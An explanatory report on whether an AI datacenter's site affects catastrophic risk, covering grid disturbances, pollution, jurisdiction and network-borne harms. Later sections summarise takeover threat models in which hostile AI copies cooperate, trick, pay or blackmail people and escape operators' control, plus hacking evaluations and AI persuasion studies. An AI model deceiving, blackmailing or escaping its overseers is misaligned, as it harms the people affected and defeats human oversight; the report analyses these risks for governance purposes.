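# Does the location of an AI datacenter affect catastrophic risk?

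## What "location" means for an AI system

Advanced AI systems run in datacenters, which are buildings or campuses that hold thousands of networked computers with their own power supply and cooling. Companies are building them quickly in many countries, some next to cities and some far from any. Whether the choice of site matters for safety is an open question in AI governance, especially for catastrophic risk, the chance that AI contributes to harm on the scale of a pandemic or a war. The answer depends largely on what "location" means, because a system that is physically far from people can still interact with them over a network.

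### What stands at the site

Servers, the computers that process and store data, use about 60% of the electricity in a modern datacenter, according to *Energy demand from AI*, an overview by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Storage systems and networking equipment use around 5% each. Cooling uses from 7% at an efficient large site to over 30% at an inefficient one. Batteries and generators supply backup power during power cuts.

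An AI datacenter has the same parts as an ordinary datacenter, but its compute (processing hardware) consists mostly of specialized chips such as graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers pack these chips tightly so that they can exchange data fast. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a standard Nvidia cabinet that holds 72 GPUs, stands a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary datacenter. Liquid carries the heat away from the chips, and large chillers release it outdoors. Satellites can photograph the chillers, so such a site is hard to hide.

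The largest sites draw as much power as a city. Epoch AI, which keeps a database of AI datacenters, defines a datacenter as one or more buildings with a common owner or operator, usually less than 10 kilometers apart. The largest by power in its database is a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. Its computers draw 1,037 megawatts, while IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* estimates that a whole conventional datacenter draws 10 to 25 megawatts.

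Companies pick AI datacenter sites mainly for their electricity supply. Epoch AI expects AI datacenters in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of American generating capacity, but it would be half of France's and 90% of Britain's, so only a few countries can host the industry at full scale.

### One model, many machines

Training is the long computation that produces a model. In its main stage, developers run tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts. The model processes enormous numbers of examples, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between its parts. These strengths are called the model weights, and after training they form a very large file of numbers.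 Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Running it to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference.

A company can copy a model's weights to ten sites and run the same model at all of them. Anthropic does roughly this with its Claude models. In April 2026 it reported that it was using over one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. A month later it agreed to use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 datacenter, which has more than 220,000 GPUs. It was also running Claude on Google's chips.

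A single named cluster may span several sites. Amazon's Project Rainier, which runs Claude, extends over Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi, according to a person familiar with the project cited in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025). Most of its chips did inference, but Anthropic switched some of them to training in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when more people were using Claude.

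A customer who sends Claude a request will not usually know where it is processed. Anthropic's *Data residency* explains that, by default, inference may run in any available geography. A separate setting controls where Anthropic stores the customer's data and runs any code that Claude writes for the task, and the United States is currently the only option. The model can therefore process a request in one country while the code it writes runs in another. An AI system's location can mean every place that stores the weights, the machines handling a given request, or the site where the next version is being trained.

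The people using the machines may be in yet another place. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of the largest AI clusters, notes that a cluster's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, because many can be used remotely through cloud services.

### Why inference goes near users and training does not

*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, counted the cloud regions (clusters of linked datacenters) run by the six largest public cloud providers in October 2023. There were 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of them offered GPUs. Customers could rent the H100, then the most powerful chip for training, in only nine regions, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. The V100, a 2017 chip that was slow for training but good enough for inference, was available in 81. The census did not measure how many chips each region held, and the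 chips on offer have changed since, but the paper's explanations, which draw on ten expert interviews, are less dated than its counts.

No user is waiting for a response while a model trains, so a developer can send the job to a distant site in another country and lose little. Providers therefore gather their best training hardware in a few places, because a critical mass of chips is more useful together than scattered around the world. During inference, a user is waiting. The interviewees mentioned voice assistants, which become awkward to use when the server is far away, and the cost of moving data over long distances. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) makes the same distinction between training and inference.

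For text, though, the delay is tiny. Epoch AI works through the numbers for a model that runs in Texas. Signals in fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so an answer takes

2,500 km ÷ 200,000 km/s = 12.5 milliseconds

to reach New York, and about 50 milliseconds to reach Tokyo, 10,000 kilometers away. A model that produces 100 words per second needs 10 seconds to write a 1,000-word answer. Latency, the delay that comes from distance, is then about one two-hundredth of the wait in Tokyo and one eight-hundredth in New York. From a datacenter on the Moon it would still be only about 2 seconds. Agora Energiewende, a German energy think tank, likewise finds that processing dominates the response time of inference. Self-driving cars and AI-driven video games may be exceptions.

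Companies keep adding inference sites abroad partly for legal reasons, and seldom for speed. Anthropic says that customers in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need infrastructure in their own region to meet rules on where data may go, and it is adding capacity in Asia and Europe partly for them. These customers need machines in a jurisdiction the rules allow, and it makes little difference to them whether those machines are 50 or 500 kilometers away.

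### Four meanings of location

Choosing where to run inference already involves three kinds of nearness: physical distance, network delay and legal jurisdiction. It helps to distinguish four kinds when considering safety.

- Distance from people: how far the buildings stand from homes, towns and cities.
- Network connection: which outside systems the computers can exchange data with, how fast, and under what restrictions.
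- Physical access: who can enter the site and touch, observe, alter, remove or switch off the equipment.
- Jurisdiction: which states have legal authority over the site, its owner or its users.

These often vary together, so they are easy to confuse. A desert campus with fast fiber links may be 100 kilometers from the nearest town, but somebody in Lagos or Tokyo can reach it over the network within a fraction of a second of the time it would take to reach a datacenter in the next street. Empty land doesn't keep people out of the buildings either. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025, and Epoch AI notes how hard it is to vet everyone on a project of that size.

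A machine room in the basement of a city-center office block could be air-gapped, meaning it has no cable or radio link to anything outside. Thousands of people might work within a few hundred meters, but the system would have no data link through which to send any of them a message. If three technicians held keys, a spy who wanted the weights would have to get through the door or recruit one of the three, and the crowd in the street wouldn't make either easier or harder. The basement would be more isolated than the other site in every respect except geography.

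If a datacenter stands in one state and belongs to a company from another, both governments have a claim to jurisdiction. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that the US Cloud Act of 2018 lets American law enforcement demand data from American companies wherever in the world the machines are. The state where the datacenter stands still has an advantage, because it can enforce its rules there without another government's permission, while other states may contest an order that reaches across a border.

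### Routes to catastrophe

There is no agreed threshold at which a serious harm becomes a catastrophe. The outcomes at issue here would kill thousands of people or more, or leave a society unable to recover or govern itself. An AI system could contribute to such an outcome in several ways, and location may matter for only some of them.

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are the usual examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

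Loss of control means an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot correct or stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, judged that AI systems at that time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously.

Theft or sabotage mostly leads to harm through the other routes. A thief who copies the weights can run the model with nobody watching. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that when a developer publishes weights, nobody can recall them, and users can more easily remove the safeguards and use the model outside any monitored environment. The same would be true of stolen weights, except that the thief would probably not share them. A saboteur might tamper with a model that hospitals or armies rely on, or wreck the machines that run it.

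Datacenters can be targets in a war between states, and perhaps a cause of one, if one government comes to fear what a rival is building. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* notes that datacenters have already been targets in conflict zones.

### Two positions, and a way to test them

One position is that a datacenter's location is nearly irrelevant to AI risk because AI systems act through networks. A system that writes malicious code, deceives people or coaches a would-be poisoner does so through data links, and so would a system that had escaped its operators' control. This network-mediated influence, which includes messages, code, payments and commands to other machines, arrives from 10,000 kilometers away almost as fast as from next door. Some of a model's abilities can also leave the site through ordinary use. In distillation, developers train one model on the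 answers of a stronger one, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that this can spread advanced capabilities even when the stronger model's weights stay secret.

The other position starts from the hardware. Training a leading model takes a huge installation that uses a lot of power and produces a lot of heat. Somebody owns it, and some government can reach it. People at the site can copy the weights, tamper with the chips, install monitoring or cut the power, and an enemy can target it. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call authority over territory the most enforceable kind that states have, and say that small states have it as well as large ones. If an AI system had to be stopped, somebody would need to get to the machines or command the people who can.

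These positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is about what the system produces and the other is about what people can do to it. They do conflict over copies. Whoever controls the only site in the world that can run a model controls the model, but closing one site does little more than reduce capacity if the weights are stored in a dozen countries or available on the open internet. How much someone thinks the site matters will therefore depend partly on how many places they expect to be able to run the most dangerous models.

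One way to sort the claims is to imagine moving an AI system to another site, with the same weights, chips, operators, users and permissions, and ask what changes. Anthropic's customers can already run a small version of this test by restricting inference to the United States instead of letting it run anywhere. Anthropic states that this option is priced at 1.1 times the standard rate on recent models. The response time may change by some milliseconds, but the model is the same, and there is no reason to expect it to give better or worse advice to a criminal.

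The effect of location is hard to isolate because real sites differ in several ways at once. A company that moves a system from a city to a foreign desert may change the guards, power supply, network and governing law as well as the distance, and any of these could account for a difference in risk. One can separate the effects by changing one thing at a time: first the distance, with the same fiber, staff and law, then the cable, then who has physical access, then the governing law. The effect also depends on how much of the system moves. If Anthropic moved a single Claude site abroad, the host government would gain power over the machines there and could perhaps obtain a copy of the weights. It could not switch Claude off, though it might be able to if every site moved.

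## Harms that depend on living near the site

Distance protects people from a hazard that weakens as it travels. Smoke disperses, noise fades and radioactive particles settle out of the air, so a person 50 kilometers away receives a smaller dose than a person at the fence. As a rough formula,

total harm = sum over all distances of (people at that distance × harm to each of them).

Empty land around a site lowers the total harm because few people live where the dose is high. This works only if the dose falls with distance and does not build up again farther away.

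### Reactors and laboratories

US law applies this idea to nuclear reactors. The rules are in Part 100 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the government publishes online as the eCFR. The section *Non-seismic siting criteria* requires every commercial power reactor site to have:

- An exclusion area, the land immediately around the reactor, where the operator controls all activity and can remove people.
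- A low population zone around that, with few enough residents that authorities could protect them in a serious accident, for example by evacuating them.
- A sufficient population center distance, which is the distance from the reactor to the nearest edge of a town of more than about 25,000 people. This must be at least a third longer than the radius of the low population zone.

If the low population zone ends 6 kilometers from the reactor, the nearest such town can begin no closer than 8 kilometers.

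The applicant works out the size of each zone from a radiation dose. *Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance* gives the method for applications from before 1997. The applicant assumes a release of radioactive material from the reactor core and calculates how it would spread. A person at the edge of the exclusion area for the first two hours should receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body, or 300 rem to the thyroid. The same limits apply to a person at the outer edge of the low population zone for as long as the radioactive cloud takes to pass. The average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources, so 25 rem is about 40 years' worth.

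According to a note in the 2012 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, these doses are reference values for judging a site against very unlikely accidents, not acceptable doses for the public. The same rules allow a less favorable site if the reactor has enough extra engineering safeguards, so better containment can partly make up for a lack of distance.

A high-containment biology laboratory is a harder case, because a pathogen released there may spread far from the site. In 1979 a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores. At least 66 people died, most of whom had been within about 4 kilometers downwind, and livestock died up to 50 kilometers away. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so the harm depended on distance and wind direction, much as it would after a release from a reactor. SARS does spread between people, and in 2004 a student who had caught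 it while working at a Beijing laboratory took a train to Anhui province, hundreds of kilometers away. Her mother caught it and died.

A remote laboratory might give health authorities more time and fewer contacts to trace. But its staff travel, and each new patient can expose others as strongly as the first one did. Such laboratories therefore rely mainly on containment, such as airlocks and filtered air, and some of the highest-security ones are in large cities, including Boston and Lyon. Whether distance would help with a datacenter depends on whether the hazard behaves more like the spores or the virus.

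### Pollution, noise, water and fire

Exhaust, like the spores, can harm people who live near the site, and most of a datacenter's exhaust comes from generating its electricity. xAI's campus on the border of Tennessee and Mississippi, which runs the chatbot Grok, had roughly 60 to 70 gas turbines on site in August 2026, according to WKMS's *Noise pollution from data centers is coming* (2026). A neighbor who can see the campus from his backyard described lost sleep and ringing in his ears, and has sued the company. xAI plans to replace the temporary turbines with about 40 permanent ones that are supposed to be quieter.

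EmPower Analytics Group, a consultancy, modeled the health effects of Vantage VA2, a datacenter in Loudoun County, Virginia, that runs on eight gas turbines. It estimated that the emissions, which could reach more than 2.5 million people, would cause 17 to 33 additional premature deaths over five years, or about one to three per million people per year. The estimate assumes that the datacenter emits as much as its permit allows, but it may emit less. These figures come from *'You just want to curse, it's that bad'*, an article on the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy. An environmental group that campaigns on the issue commissioned the study.

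Environmental Protection Network's *The Hidden Health Costs of AI Data Centers* (2026), a report from an advocacy group, cites an estimate that air pollution linked to US datacenters could cost $11.7 billion to $20.9 billion a year in public health by 2028. In the high-growth scenario, the pollution could contribute to about 1,300 premature deaths. Much of it comes from power plants that supply the grid and may be far from the datacenters, so moving a datacenter out of a city does not help people who live near those plants.

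Noise fades faster. Cooling fans and transformers can reach 80 decibels at the property line, according to BGR's *How Far Away Can You Hear AI Data Centers?*, and generators under heavy load are audible up to a mile away. In open air, the level from a compact source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If the property line is 100 meters from the fans, the level at distance r is roughly

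80 − 20 × log₁₀(r ÷ 100 m) decibels,

or 56 decibels at one mile. Air and ground absorb some of the rest, though low-frequency hum carries further. Researchers have not settled whether that hum damages health.

The harm from a datacenter's water use depends on who shares the supply. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists concerns about datacenters drawing on scarce water in South Africa, Kenya and India. How much water a site uses varies greatly with its cooling system. Evaporating a liter of water carries away about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so a site that shed 1 gigawatt entirely by evaporation would lose about 36 million liters a day, roughly what 120,000 Americans use at home. A site that circulates its coolant in a closed loop and releases the heat through dry chillers would use far less.

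Battery fires are dangerous mainly to people in or near the building. In September 2025, a lithium-ion battery fire at a South Korean government datacenter in Daejeon injured one worker. It also took more than 600 government systems offline, which affected people across the country.

These harms are real, and some are deadly. A few years at 1,300 deaths each would reach this report's threshold for a catastrophe, which is thousands of deaths. But those deaths would come from many sites and power plants, and would build up slowly enough for governments to respond with known remedies such as cleaner power and exhaust controls. The harms also have little to do with what an AI system can do, since a datacenter that streamed films with the same turbines would cause the same pollution.

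### When a large site drops off the grid

The most plausible way for a datacenter to physically harm a whole region is by disrupting the electricity grid. Supply and demand on a grid must match from second to second. If a large customer such as a datacenter suddenly disconnects, the generators briefly produce more power than customers are using. This makes them spin faster, which raises the frequency of the current above its normal level (60 hertz in North America). Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. If either rises too far, equipment may be damaged or disconnect to protect itself, which can set off further failures.

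On July 10, 2024, the grid in Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of datacenters, lost about 1,500 megawatts of datacenter demand. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, describes the event in its *Incident Review*. At about 7 p.m., a surge protector failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line. Automatic equipment tried to restore the line three times from each end, which caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the grid's protection systems cleared them correctly.

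The datacenters were built to protect their computers from this kind of disturbance, so their systems switched to batteries or backup generators when the voltage dipped. Many systems also counted the dips. After three within a minute, a typical system moves the whole site to backup power until somebody reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand disconnected from the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

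Grid frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage in the area rose to 7% above nominal, and operators lowered it by switching off equipment that supports voltage. NERC found no serious harm but warned that the risk would grow as the datacenters did. Each site had acted sensibly to protect itself, but so many did so at once that they disturbed the grid.

A similar loss followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on July 22, 2026. According to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and many other eastern states, a mechanical failure took out another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia, and 2,970 megawatts of datacenter demand left the grid. The resulting voltage rise caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM's total load fell nearly 4%, from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. Its operators cut generation and restored the balance within nine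 minutes. The second wave is more worrying than the size of the loss because it shows that when some datacenters disconnect, they can cause others to do the same.

The danger from a given loss depends on the size of the grid. Just after the loss, the frequency rises at a rate of about

lost demand × 60 Hz ÷ (2 × H × generating capacity),

where H, measured in seconds, expresses how much energy the spinning generators store. Mughees and colleagues simulated a 2-gigawatt campus leaving a grid with 30 gigawatts of generators and H = 4 seconds. The formula gives

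2 × 60 ÷ (2 × 4 × 30) = 0.5 hertz per second,

and their detailed model gave 0.46. On a grid ten times as large, the rate would be a tenth of that. The 2026 loss was nearly twice as big as the one they simulated, but it happened on the Eastern Interconnection, the huge connected grid that covers most of eastern North America, and the frequency peaked at only 60.092 hertz.

Regulators were already acting before the 2026 event. NERC issued an alert in September 2025, and its follow-up report covered about 33,000 megawatts of operating datacenter load. Grid models could not predict how 77% of that load would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*. In May 2026 NERC moved to its highest alert level with *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), which lists seven non-mandatory actions for grid companies, such as modeling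 datacenters separately from other loads and testing them before they start operating.

On July 16, six days before the largest loss, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit binding standards by the end of the year (POWER Magazine, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026). The draft covers sites of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

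A ride-through rule, which requires a site to stay connected through brief voltage dips, would address the Virginia losses most directly. PJM doesn't expect NERC's version until 2027. PJM filed its own version in November (The Vanguard USA, *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*, 2026).

### When training makes demand swing

A datacenter can also disturb the grid while it stays connected. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then wait while they exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together, by tens of megawatts at some sites. Grids have natural oscillations, in which generators in one region speed up while those in another slow down. If the swings in demand match the frequency of one of these oscillations, they can amplify it.

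Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, simulated how swings in datacenters' power demand affect three test grids. One grid contained a 150-megawatt datacenter and had only a weak link to the wider network. As the swings grew, the voltage oscillated more and more until the grid became unstable, even though it would have recovered from any small disturbance. With a stronger link, the oscillations stayed within bounds. When the demand of two nearby datacenters swung in opposite directions, the oscillation fell to about 3% of what one of them caused alone, so companies might reduce the problem by coordinating their schedules.

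There may be no arrangement of datacenter sites that avoids power oscillations on the grid. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modeled the western North American grid with seven large datacenters. Concentrating the same demand in three bigger ones made the oscillations worse, and in one case lowered the voltage so far that the simulation stopped. Spreading the datacenters out also made the oscillations worse, contrary to what Ko and Zhu expected, because the sites then excited more of the grid's natural frequencies. Smoothing the demand inside the datacenters worked better than adding damping to the generators.

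These are simulations, but utilities have seen milder versions. Mughees and colleagues describe a persistent oscillation in Northern Virginia that the utility Dominion Energy traced to a single datacenter campus. *Rented Oscillations* (2026) warns that an adversary could deliberately cause harmful swings, and the adversary would not need to be near the site.

None of the datacenter incidents above caused a blackout, but past blackouts give an idea of how bad one could be. In April 2025, rising voltage and a chain of disconnections blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. Datacenters had no known part in it, and most customers had power again within a day. The Texas winter storm of February 2021 left millions of people without power in freezing weather and killed 246 people by the state's count. A datacenter that triggered a long blackout in extreme weather could plausibly contribute to hundreds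 of deaths. Thousands of deaths would probably require a wider or longer blackout than the ones in Spain and Portugal or Texas.

### Electrical distance

The relevant distance for grid hazards is electrical distance, which reflects how strongly a change at one connection point affects voltages and generators at another. It depends on the lines and transformers between the two points and can differ greatly from distance on a map. In one of the test grids that Krajacic and colleagues used, a datacenter had the most effect on its own area and an electrically close area. Some oscillations spread across a whole interconnection, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026).

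El Paso, in the far west of Texas, is on the western grid with Seattle, while Dallas is on a separate Texas grid. The Texas grid connects to the rest of the country only through converters to the eastern grid, and these converters block most disturbances of this kind. A datacenter in El Paso that disturbs the grid could therefore affect Seattle, over 2,000 kilometers away, more than Dallas, which is less than half as far.

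### Moving a site from 5 to 500 kilometers

Suppose a company moves a 1-gigawatt datacenter from 5 kilometers outside a city to 500 kilometers away. The site keeps the same equipment, staff and fiber connection, and it still draws power from the same grid and some gas turbines of its own.

| Hazard | Effect on the city at 5 km | Effect on the city at 500 km |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A faint hum at most | None |
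| Exhaust from the site's turbines | Residents breathe some of it | Very dilute |
| Exhaust from grid power plants | Depends on where the plants are | Depends on where the plants are |
| Water use | Competes with the city if they share a supply | Usually none |
| Battery fire | Smoke may reach some homes | No smoke, but the same loss of service |
| Sudden loss of demand | Local voltage jump, and a frequency rise across the grid | Smaller voltage jump, but a similar frequency rise |
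| Swings during training | Depends on the connection point | Could be smaller or larger |

By the formula above, the noise would be about 46 decibels at 5 kilometers, before accounting for absorption by the air. Most of the benefit of distance therefore comes in the first few kilometers, and a site 20 kilometers away would spare the city almost as much noise as one 500 kilometers away. Exhaust travels further, but it too is worst close to the turbines. The total harm also depends on who lives near the new site, since a town of 2,000 people next to the fence would be exposed to the noise instead.

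Moving a datacenter from a city to a remote area might increase the city's risk of losing power. Remote areas often have fewer generators and weaker lines, and in simulations by Krajacic and colleagues, the same power swings did more damage on a weak grid. The move would add only about 2.5 milliseconds to a signal's trip to the city, but it would put residents farther from a military target.

The company could avoid most of the grid problem by disconnecting from the grid and generating all its own power. If it used gas, it would need more turbines, and people living near the new site would breathe more exhaust.

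## What an AI system can do through a network

Noise, exhaust and power swings come from the datacenter itself. The harms peculiar to AI, such as cyberattacks and help with weapons, leave the site as data. The argument that distance is irrelevant to them has three premises:

1. An AI system affects the outside world only through its outputs, meaning the text, code, payments and commands that it sends.
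2. Networks carry those outputs almost equally well from anywhere on Earth.
3. The outputs are enough to cause a catastrophe.

If all three are true, building the datacenter far from people gives them almost no protection from what the system does.

The first premise is nearly true by definition. Running a model produces numbers, which other software turns into words or actions. The exceptions are side effects of the hardware, such as heat and swings in power demand that can disturb a grid.

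The third premise, that an AI system can cause a catastrophe through data alone, is the most disputed. If it is false, that alone doesn't show that remote sites are safer. A system that can't cause a catastrophe this way is harmless in this respect whether it is in a desert or a city, unless being in the city gives it what it lacks. The case for remote sites therefore requires an example of something an AI system can do to people nearby but not to people far away.

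### People on another planet

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagines a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilization using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore about an equally large population of AI systems without bodies.

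His AI systems are no smarter than skilled people, but there are a great many of them. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

Karnofsky estimates that several hundred million copies of an AI system could work for a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money and rent more hardware to run more copies. The estimate depends on rough guesses about a system built around 2036. Karnofsky also assumes that the copies share a hostile goal and cooperate, and leaves the reasons they would to other posts.

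Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares list ways an AI system could affect the physical world in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A system that can talk to users or use the internet could pay, trick, blackmail or ask people to do things for it. They compare this to crime bosses running their empires from prison. They write that the system could also take over robots, or that it might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

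A list of possible routes doesn't establish that any of them would work. But the prison comparison is useful for thinking about location. An imprisoned boss's power depends on phone calls and visitors, so moving him 500 kilometers farther away would not reduce his power much if he kept the phone.

### How much delay distance adds

Light travels through fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a message to a datacenter 10,000 kilometers away and its reply take at least 100 milliseconds. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometers apart, so the minimum for the longest round trip is about 200 milliseconds. Real round trips can take twice as long because cables make detours and the equipment along the route adds delays.

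This matters for a task if the system needs fresh information before each move and has to move quickly. If a controller must send a command and hear back within T milliseconds, it can be at most

200 × T ÷ 2 = 100 × T kilometers

away, even if its own calculations take no time.

| Distance | Shortest round trip | What a distant controller could do |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 1 millisecond | Correct a walking robot's balance 1,000 times a second |
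| 500 km | 5 milliseconds | Correct a machine's movements 200 times a second |
| 10,000 km | 100 milliseconds | Hold a phone call, write code, tell a robot which box to lift |
| 180 million km (Mars, at times) | 20 minutes | Exchange email, or send a program that runs by itself |

At 10,000 kilometers, signal delay makes it difficult to control fast machines directly. A car on a highway moves about 3 meters in 100 milliseconds. US Air Force crews in Nevada have flown drones over other continents by satellite with a delay of a second or more, but a second crew near the runway traditionally handled takeoff and landing. Some financial trading is even more sensitive to delay, so trading firms pay to put their computers in the same building as the exchange's.

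An AI system can easily get around much of this. If it runs in Texas and needs fast reactions in Frankfurt, it can rent a server in Frankfurt and send it a program. Karnofsky notes that customers generally don't have to show up in person to rent one.

A delay of several minutes would be an obstacle. With a 20-minute round trip, a conversation with six replies would involve two hours of waiting, and a break-in that took 10,000 consecutive exchanges with the target would involve about 139 days. Karnofsky's thought experiment about a hostile planet works only because he gives its inhabitants an ordinary internet connection, without the delay that an actual planet would have.

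NASA handles this delay on Mars by sending its rovers a batch of commands and letting them find their own way around rocks. Hostile aliens could likewise send a program to a computer on Earth, and an AI system could send a copy of itself if a computer on Earth could run it. The delay would then protect people only until the program arrived. No site on Earth is far enough away to cause such a delay. An operator could delay a system's messages on purpose, but that would work just as well in the middle of a city.

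The second premise is therefore true of almost everything except fast control of machines. Determining whether the outputs are enough for a catastrophe requires examining each channel separately.

### Breaking into computers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tests how well AI models can hack. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports the results on AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, which belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. Unlike in AISI's earlier tests, the designers did not deliberately include a way to break in.

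Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network whose Windows computers are in three separately managed groups, for corporate work, administration and research. The model starts on a machine that has hacking tools and a network connection but no login for the company's systems. It has to recover the scrambled password of the research group's main administrator account, which would give it control of that group. AISI gave the models this goal and no further guidance.

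OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. The two successful models formed hypotheses about the company's systems, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools.

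The test was easier than a real attack in important ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The computers ran automated protection, but no security team was there to notice an intruder who stayed for 15 hours. A setup error also let the models send traffic that seemed to come from inside the network, so they skipped much of the work of getting in. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks that start inside the network separately from those that start outside it (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

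Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does not think the result means AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. But Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves. He expects openly available models to have similar abilities during 2027.

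The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra by having it attack real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges.

Distance would barely have affected the Zero Energy result. If a run needed 10,000 exchanges in sequence and the target was 10,000 kilometers away, the delay would add

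10,000 × 0.1 seconds = 1,000 seconds,

or about 17 minutes, to a job of 15 hours.

An attacker with a stolen password would still have to do much more to kill thousands of people, and the most direct way would be to attack infrastructure such as power and water. The NCSC considers an AI-powered ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure highly likely by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. Human hackers have already disrupted infrastructure remotely. In December 2015, intruders took control of equipment at three Ukrainian power companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. The companies restored power within hours by sending crews to the substations to close the switches by hand. To cause a longer blackout, an attacker would have to damage equipment that takes months to replace, or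 keep breaking in faster than the crews could restore power.

### Changing people's minds

An AI system that can't do something itself might persuade a person to do it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the first of four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

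Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a professional canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

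The AI systems seem to have won by writing more and faster. They wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Opinions moved further in conversations with more factual claims, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. An extra 100 milliseconds of delay per reply would make no practical difference to this advantage.

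In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

Outside a paid study, people also have to be willing to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. Since a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through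 an open attempt at persuasion, the researchers think survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

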